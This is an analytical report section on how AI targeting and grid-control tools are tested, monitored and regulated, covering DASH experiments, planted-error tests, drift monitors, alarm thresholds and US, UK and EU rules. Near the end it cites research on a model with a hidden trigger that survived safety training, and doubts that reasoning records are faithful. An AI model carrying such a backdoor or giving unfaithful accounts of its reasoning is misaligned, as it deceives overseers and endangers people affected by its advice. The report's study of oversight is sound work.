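All these figures come from Air Force and Space Force officials. For DASH 2, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. But Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that the errors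 were subtle, such as failing to consider which type of sensor suits the weather. Because people also produce many bad plans, a tool can match their accuracy and still produce many of them.

In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This suggests that some faults are easy to repair once testers find them, but it also means that one fault was making at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid. The 6,000 solutions came from only about 20 problems, so they are weak evidence about other situations.

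DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes a DASH 3 result that looks much stronger, but the 97% is the best tool's score, and seven teams took part. If seven tools were each right 90% of the time, and judges marked 30 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool scored 97% or higher would be 76%. The low human score also needs explaining, because if trained operators fail a test half the time, it is either very hard or very strictly marked.

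The organisers could not fully simulate weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the weather-related errors seen in DASH 2. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team, said the team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this result with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. Yet 3% of even the best tool's plans were not viable, and a plan with no invented facts can still use the wrong sensor.

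Larger trials followed in 2026. The Air Force tested several companies' tools for two weeks in May (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Officials reported faster decisions but were still analysing the data in July. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later DASH event in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers measured the crew's workload. That event used government-owned software that lets competing tools run in one test environment. Testers could use it to give every tool the same difficult cases.

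### Planting errors to measure detection

An inserted-error test measures how often people catch a tool's mistakes, which speed trials do not show. Testers add known errors to ordinary work and count how many the operators report. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The test described earlier for target databases, in which civilian buildings carry old military labels, applies the same method to a whole targeting process.

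Planted errors must be rare, or operators will search harder than usual. But testers need enough of them to estimate the detection rate. If operators catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. At one planted error per 100 recommendations, 100 errors require 10,000 recommendations, or 50 days' work for a team that reviews 200 a day. In live operations, someone who knows where the errors are must also stop any that operators miss from taking effect.

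Testers can plant errors, such as stale records or unsafe switching plans, to find out whether reviewers overlook them. These tests cannot reveal an unknown fault in the model, because testers can only plant errors they already know about.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed measures that would suit such a test in a control room. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they studied a neural network that recommends how to keep a simulated grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. Because such a problem has several good answers, they measured how long the operator took, how much the operator changed the grid, and how far the grid was outside its operating limits, rather than comparing the operator's actions with a single correct solution. They also recorded heart-rate variability,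 which falls as mental workload rises.

The study tried out its method with one pilot participant, so it cannot show whether the tool is safe. Measuring how well operators catch errors would require including wrong recommendations and recruiting many more operators. The measure of broken limits would then show whether accepting a bad recommendation had made the grid less safe.

### Running the system without acting on it

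In parallel running, the AI system receives live data and makes recommendations, but nobody acts on them. Staff keep using the old method, and engineers later compare the two. This can expose late or missing data, drift, and inputs that the training data did not include, without putting anyone at risk.

Parallel running works best for forecasts. A tool that forecasts demand every five minutes makes 105,120 forecasts a year, and engineers can check each one against actual demand. But those forecasts cover only one winter. If a severe freeze occurs once every ten years on average, a one-year trial has about a 10% chance of including one, and a trial would need to last about 30 years to have a 95% chance.

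Parallel running is less informative about recommended actions. Suppose the software recommends blocking a northern road, but the commander blocks the southern one and the enemy convoy turns north. Nobody can know where the convoy would have gone if the commander had followed the software's advice. The same problem arises when a grid controller recommends switching a line and the operator does not switch it, although engineers can calculate the likely effect of switching it.

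Teams often save time by examining only the cases where the software and the staff disagree, but this misses errors that both make. At Minab, a targeting tool running in parallel would have agreed with staff who relied on the same outdated record. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree against a separate source, such as a recent image.

Parallel running also cannot reveal automation bias, because nobody relies on the tool's output during the trial. A tool may have an excellent record in a parallel trial and then cause accidents in service because operators stop checking it.

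### Staged release

After parallel running, an organisation can let people act on the system's output, starting where mistakes do little harm. CISA and its partners advise operators to test first on infrastructure built for the purpose, then on more realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then in live operations.

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, helps electric utilities decide which uses of AI should come first. It sorts uses into four levels by the harm a failure could cause. Predicting maintenance needs is at the lowest level because engineers have weeks to review a prediction. Bidding in energy markets is one level higher because a bad bid loses money but does not directly threaten the grid. The workbook advises utilities to measure existing performance beforehand and to set the thresholds for moving from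 a pilot to full use.

Staged release quickly exposes common faults, such as incompatible data formats, while few people depend on the system, but rare faults usually go undetected. Suppose a fault occurs once in 50,000 uses and each control room uses the tool 100 times a day. A 30-day pilot in one room has a 6% chance of revealing the fault. If 100 rooms then adopt the tool, the fault will appear about once every five days.

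Success at a low level is also weak evidence of success at a higher one. Engineers may have several weeks to correct a maintenance tool's mistakes, so its record is a poor guide to how a similar model would perform when operators have two minutes to respond.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift

Monitoring has to cover the rare cases that earlier trials missed. One approach is to measure how far each new input lies from the training data. Checking each quantity in the input separately will not reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values.

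Suppose x is the temperature on a summer day and y is electricity demand, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the correlation between them is r, engineers can calculate a distance d from

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²).

Hot days usually bring high demand, so this example assumes a correlation of r = 0.9 between temperature and demand. A day on which both are 2 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If temperature is 2 above average but demand is 2 below, the distance is 8.9. Each value is as far from its average as before, but the combination is very unusual, which could mean that a meter has failed or that many customers have already lost power.

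Images and text are harder to monitor because they can't easily be reduced to a few meaningful numbers. Engineers can instead measure distances between the model's internal values for different inputs, but the model may represent two very different scenes in similar ways.

Drift is gradual, so engineers have to compare many results over time. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a measurement moves outside its usual range. This can miss slow drift if the usual range is updated from recent results. Suppose a forecast's weekly error starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points a week, and an alarm sounds when the error is more than 1.2 points above a reference value. If the reference is fixed at 2%, the alarm sounds after about 12 weeks. If the reference is the average of the previous ten weeks, it rises with the error and stays only 0.55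 points below it, so the alarm still hasn't sounded after a year, when the error has reached 7.2%.

Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed reference, which for an agent with memory is a frozen copy of the system as approved. Engineers periodically give the copy and the working system the same live inputs. If the outputs differ, the agent's accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour. But the comparison will not reveal faults that the approved version already had, because both systems will repeat them.

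### Balancing missed warnings and false alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold. Suppose a control-room tool handles 100,000 cases a year, ten of them dangerous. The table shows three possible thresholds for a monitor that warns operators about dangerous cases.

| Setting | Dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
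| Medium | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Even the strict setting, which wrongly flags only one safe case in 1,000, produces 20 false alarms for every real one. Moving from medium to sensitive catches one more dangerous case each year but adds 4,000 false alarms. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, that adds 1,000 hours of work a year, which a utility might gladly accept to prevent a major blackout.

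But the calculation assumes that operators investigate every alarm. The sensitive setting produces almost 14 a day, and nearly all are false. If operators investigate only half of them, they will stop an average of 4.5 dangerous cases a year, fewer than the five they would stop by investigating every alarm at the strict setting. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events, and warn that alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

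A second check that uses different data can improve the balance between real and false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms from the sensitive setting and 5% of the false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. Operators would then receive about eight real alarms and 250 false ones. They would catch as many dangerous cases as with the medium setting but receive a quarter as many false alarms.

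### Hard limits and fallback

Some outputs are dangerous enough to block automatically. For an agent, Richard and colleagues describe checking the model's output when it becomes a command to another program. The check could stop an agent from reassigning a unit without a commander's approval, whatever reasoning the agent gives. It works best for actions that engineers can define exactly, and it cannot be used to assess whether written military advice is sound.

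The system also needs a fallback for when its output goes outside safe limits or the monitor detects serious drift. CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. Jones and colleagues suggest switching to conservative rules instead of shutting down completely, and ask whether an operator can take over without restarting the system.

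A fallback can fail if too few people know how to use it or if it cannot handle the workload, as with the manual entry of flight plans in the UK in 2023. Operators need regular practice on busy days as well as quiet ones. They also need enough time to switch. A control room that needs ten minutes to return to manual work cannot rely on a monitor that warns it two minutes before a line overloads.

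### Assurance cases and approvals that expire

An assurance case combines the results of tests and monitoring. It consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for that claim, and the argument connecting the two. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case for agents, because agents may behave differently in use than in a test. Agents weaken eight common testing assumptions, so even many test results may support only a modest claim.

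"The forecasting tool is safe" is too broad to test. A narrower claim would be that its two-hour demand forecast is within 3% of actual demand in 99.9% of cases when the temperature is between −5°C and 38°C and no more than one major line is out of service. A year of parallel running could provide the evidence, but the claim would also need an argument that next year will resemble the last one, for example because the model, sensors and customers will be much the same. If a large data centre connects to the grid, that argument may fail even though the evidence has not changed.

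The temperatures and line outages in this claim define an operating envelope. Developers of automated driving already declare one, listing the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a vehicle. Richard and colleagues warn that military operations are harder to describe in advance and that an enemy can interfere with the conditions.

They also recommend measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs by repeating each task with the same model, tools and starting memory. Testers can then see whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few, and can more easily recognise a real change later. For example, an agent that normally recommends an option in 70% of runs will recommend it in ten or fewer of 20 runs about 5% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

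Finally, they propose that approvals expire under stated conditions and that a named person or office be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An approval might lapse when the agent receives a new tool, its behaviour moves outside the measured range, or a set date passes.

| Remedy | Experience so far | Main gap for military agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow claims with a stated operating envelope | Automated driving | An enemy can change the conditions |
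| Checks on actions before they take effect | Tests on software agents | Few operating conditions tested |
| Measured variation between runs | Benchmarks for agents | No agreed limit on acceptable variation |
| Approvals that expire or depend on changes | Rules for changes to medical devices; models from aviation and nuclear power | Nobody knows how much change should end an approval |

These remedies have some support in other fields, but Richard and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods come from preprints and have not been validated in military command. Expiry could also be hard to enforce. A commander who depends on a tool mid-campaign is unlikely to switch it off because a date has passed, unless the staff have practised working without it.

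### Whether the first victims reveal the fault

Critics can object that monitoring in service turns the public into test subjects. If a fault is too rare to appear in trials, the people it harms may be the first to discover it. Palantir reportedly added a check for inconsistent target records only after the strike on the school in Minab.

Parallel running reduces this risk, because a fault that appears during the trial harms nobody. Near-miss reporting can help afterwards. A near miss is an error that someone catches before it causes harm, such as a wrong target that a reviewer rejects. If reviewers catch 90% of errors of a certain kind and report half of those they catch, then 45% of errors lead to a report and 10% lead to harm. The chance that a report comes before the first harm is

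0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. If reviewers reported every error they caught, it would be 90%. People are more likely to report near misses if they don't expect punishment, which is why NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers.

A warning before the first harm is much less likely when everyone relies on the same false information. If reviewers catch only 5% of the resulting errors and report half of those, the chance is about 3%. A report also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site never did.

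## Who requires testing and who can carry it out

A commander or a utility in a hurry may skip trials and monitoring unless a rule requires them. Most current rules require an organisation to follow a testing process, but few require evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough. Testers also need qualified staff and enough access to the model.

### American military rules

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. This requirement concerns rare failures, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate.

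Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. However, it does cover functions that find targets and prioritise them for an operator when they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same functions in a separate planning platform such as Maven fall outside it, although an error in either system could send a missile to the wrong building. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one accountable person for each engagement and require legal reviews of decision support software.

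The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual that took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones. In operational testing, typical users try a system under realistic conditions. The manual applies to systems that the Pentagon acquires by unusual routes as well as the normal one. This matters for Maven, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) gave as an example of AI that the Air Force added to a major programme after fielding, outside the traditional acquisition process. The manual's stated purpose is to assign responsibilities and provide procedures, not to set an acceptable failure rate.

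The Pentagon's 2025 guidance on testing AI is advisory and comes in two guidebooks. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish instructions and manuals, which set requirements, from guidebooks, which add detail. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), released in February, covers the tests that engineers run while they are still designing a system. A second guidebook, released in September, covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The office responsible for developmental testing acknowledges that methods for testing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

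Congress has also required a standard framework for assessing AI models, in section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026. Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote before a Pentagon team had developed the framework, and asked for more money for testing in the meantime.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. It directs officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. At 1,000 cases a day, a 30,000-case test would take all 30 days and leave no time to repair a fault and test again. The strategy also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive and the manual are department policies, so they bind staff only as long as senior officials keep them in force.

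### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including planning tools as well as weapons. Teams must manage a system's risks and gather evidence throughout its life, and senior officers are responsible for ensuring this happens. But the directive sets no common limit on rare failures, so each project has to justify its own level of acceptable risk.

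NATO's members have agreed that AI applications should have well-defined uses and that testing should cover safety and robustness within those uses. The commitment is political, and each country applies it through its own procedures. It does not cover what happens when a hurried staff uses a tool outside its defined use.

### Grid standards and advice to infrastructure operators

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become mandatory for the power grid once FERC approves them. They apply to whatever software a grid operator uses, and some address rare failures directly. TOP-010, for example, requires control rooms to have a monitor that warns operators when the alarm software stops working. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. Planning standards require engineers to simulate severe equipment failures, and a newer one, TPL-008, requires them to simulate extreme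 heat and cold as well.

These standards require evidence about the grid rather than about any AI model. An engineer can show that the network would survive a freeze without showing that the demand model would forecast demand correctly during one. Another standard, CIP-010, requires operators of the most critical control systems to test changes before installing them, but those tests check whether security protections still work, so a new model could pass while giving bad advice. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations discusses such tools more directly, but it is not binding.

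The joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 is also voluntary. It comes closer to asking for evidence about rare failures, because it tells operators to identify the states in which an AI system can stop giving accurate results. It also says operators should ask vendors whether their tests covered the operating systems and communication protocols used on site. CISA and its partners acknowledge two obstacles: international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial sites require.

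### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will create binding duties for some infrastructure AI. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a demand forecast does, because its purpose is to schedule power stations, although a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout.

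These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards were late and the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so an old system could stay in a control room for years without meeting them.

The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks, design for robustness and test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This could produce evidence about rare failures, depending on the threshold. The Act requires the threshold to suit the system's purpose but doesn't give a number. A provider that chose a limit of 1 failure in 100 could meet it with about 300 error-free cases, too few to show much about rare failures. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance.

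The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release and to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Designers must enable human supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness reduces this bias much less than practice with real errors does.

None of this applies to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's reasons are that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is the better framework for the use of force. The exclusion depends on how the system is used, not on who built it. If a company sells the same forecasting model to an army and a water utility, the army's use is exempt, but the utility's is covered if the model is a safety component. If an air force lends a damage-mapping tool to civilian rescuers after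 an earthquake, the rescuers' use falls within the Act's scope.

As a result, a pressure monitor at a waterworks will face stricter European testing rules than software that recommends targets. Governments can set their own testing rules for military software, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether anyone follows them.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it requires or advises about rare failures |
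|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy for weapons | Minimise failures that could cause unintended attacks; no maximum rate |
| Department of Defense manual 5000.101 | Binding policy for AI-enabled systems | Mainly a testing process |
| Pentagon guidebooks of 2025 | Advice | Methods, with no duty to use them |
| British JSP 936 | Binding policy for defence AI | Evidence throughout a system's life; no common limit |
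| NATO principles | Political commitment | Testing within defined uses |
| NERC standards | Binding on grid companies in the US | Studies of rare events on the grid, not of AI errors |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Advice | Find the states in which the AI fails |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk infrastructure AI from 2 December 2027 | Tests against probabilistic thresholds, with no number given |

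### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing. The armed services run most of the tests. DOT&E examines their plans and results and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

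Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they start from different counts. DefenseScoop quotes a defence official who said the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists authorised civilian posts by unit in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and the totals below add those up. In a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees cited GAO's briefing slides for a higher starting figure.

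| Count | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, in DefenseScoop | 94 | 45 (planned) | 52% |
| Authorised civilian posts, in GAO's table | 89 | 30 (June 2025) | 66% |
| Authorised civilian posts, in the letter from the Office of Senator Warren | 126 | 30 | 76% |

The letter does not explain why it starts from 126 posts instead of 89. It also puts the overall staffing cut at about 74%, which matches none of these counts exactly. GAO's table shows 45 posts in January 2026, half as many as before the cut. GAO labels them all civilian, which would mean the office had regained 15 posts. But 45 is also the total number of civilians and service members that Hegseth allowed, so the apparent increase may only reflect a change in what the table counts.

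The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, a reduction of 35%. GAO says several factors contributed to this. Even with fewer programmes, the number per authorised civilian post rose from about 3.0 to 5.8. With 45 posts, it would be 3.8. According to the letter, GAO found that some staff had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

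The order ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that also managed the office's raw test data. Staff lost access to the central data for about two months. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn which weapons had failed their tests.

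The cut's effect on safety is disputed. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought it might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO, as quoted in the letter, found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The letter's signatories oppose the cut, but this finding comes from a GAO audit, though it concerns a risk rather than an accident that has happened.

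For AI, losing independent reviewers may matter more than the number of tests, because a military service can run thousands of successful trials that leave out the dangerous condition. Independent reviewers have more reason to ask about that condition. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. But GAO's table groups posts by type of warfare, so it does not show how many people who understood machine learning left the office.

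### Too few testers and too little access

The shortage of qualified people predates these cuts. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. One speaker told their committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". Engineers traditionally finish developmental tests before operational testers begin, but that sequence did not suit models that need continual retraining. The Air Force has run many AI experiments since, so the 2023 findings are better evidence of how the problem began than of how large it is now. A more recent page from the Royal Australian Air Force reports experts' warnings that the Pentagon still lacks the workforce and infrastructure to verify AI independently, but it gives no staffing figures.

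Even skilled testers can do little without access. If a vendor only lets them submit questions and read answers, they can count failures, but they cannot tell whether the model had already seen the test cases in training. Suppose a model makes no errors on 30,000 cases. Testers who know nothing about the training data will report an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the model had seen half of those cases in training, only 15,000 were new, and the upper limit should be 1 in 5,000.

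Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that the military may rely on commercial models that nobody has tested sufficiently for its purposes. They cite research in which a model behaved normally until it was given a particular trigger, and standard safety measures did not remove this hidden behaviour. They recommend that contracts require vendors to disclose the limits on interpreting a model and to provide readable records of its reasoning. Such records would help only if they reflected how the model actually reached its answer, which is difficult to verify.

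Infrastructure operators have a similar problem and less bargaining power. CISA and its partners advise them to write audit rights into cloud contracts, and to either audit an AI system themselves or get proof that the vendor has. A small water company with no machine-learning engineers will usually have to accept the vendor's proof.

Data on how models behave in use are also hard to obtain. According to the National Academies, aircraft and sensors need to record a model's inputs and behavior and send them to the people who retrain and retest it. Many commercial tools for doing this assume a constant fast connection, which forces at the front often lack. Data on the failures that testers most need to see may therefore arrive last or not at all.

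### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argued that DOT&E's redundant work impeded the Pentagon's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", as Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports. He also expected to save $300 million a year. There is a case for speed apart from those savings, because soldiers may die while a tool that could have warned them waits for approval, and an enemy can change its tactics during a long test. Schmidt and colleagues describe American drone contracts that took as little as 110 days from concept to award, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes.

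Delay can also harm electricity customers. ERCOT notes that operators must respond quickly to changes in demand and generation, and it expects machine learning to help them decide faster and with better information. A utility that waits a year for a better forecasting tool may face a shortage that the tool would have predicted.

The opposing argument is that early release shifts the burden of finding faults to soldiers, civilians and customers. Schmidt and colleagues write that programme offices and contractors sometimes accept a greater risk of failure in operation to reduce the risk of missing a deadline. Troops have received drones that could not link with a Navy ship and an AI guidance system that failed under jamming. Poor testing can also slow adoption, because soldiers who have little evidence that a tool works may not use it.

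Schmidt signed the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual as director of DOT&E, so he has a professional stake in the office. But he and his colleagues suggest changing the old process by counting results from developmental tests towards operational findings, which would avoid repeating some work. They also report the Pentagon leadership's reply that a smaller workforce forces testers to innovate, but they object that the automated tools meant to replace people are still close to prototypes.

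A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the delay. Suppose a tool would prevent two deaths a month and a full test takes six months, so waiting would cause 12 deaths. If a hidden fault would kill 200 people, the test prevents more deaths than the delay causes only if it has more than a 6% chance of revealing the fault in time. Ordinary trials often have a much smaller chance of revealing a rare fault. A two-week search aimed at dangerous conditions would cause about one death through delay, so a 1% chance of finding the fault would be enough to justify it.

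The calculation supports testing that looks for severe failures early rather than waiting for a long run of routine successes. But it counts all lives equally and doesn't account for who bears the risk. A commander benefits from a faster targeting tool, while people living near a wrongly chosen target suffer much of the harm from its errors and have no say in when the test ends.

Better organisation could reduce the delay. The letter to Hegseth cites a December 2025 GAO report, which found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. Testers who join at the end have to learn the system before they can examine it, and any faults they find are harder to repair. To help the Pentagon field effective AI quickly without overlooking critical risks, Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance process built on specific claims.

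Cutting the number of reviewers speeds up mandatory reviews only if some systems receive less scrutiny or none, because otherwise the remaining staff have longer queues. According to the letter, GAO raised a related concern that the services might be using faster acquisition routes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to perform its legal duties, but a larger budget would not quickly replace the experts who left.
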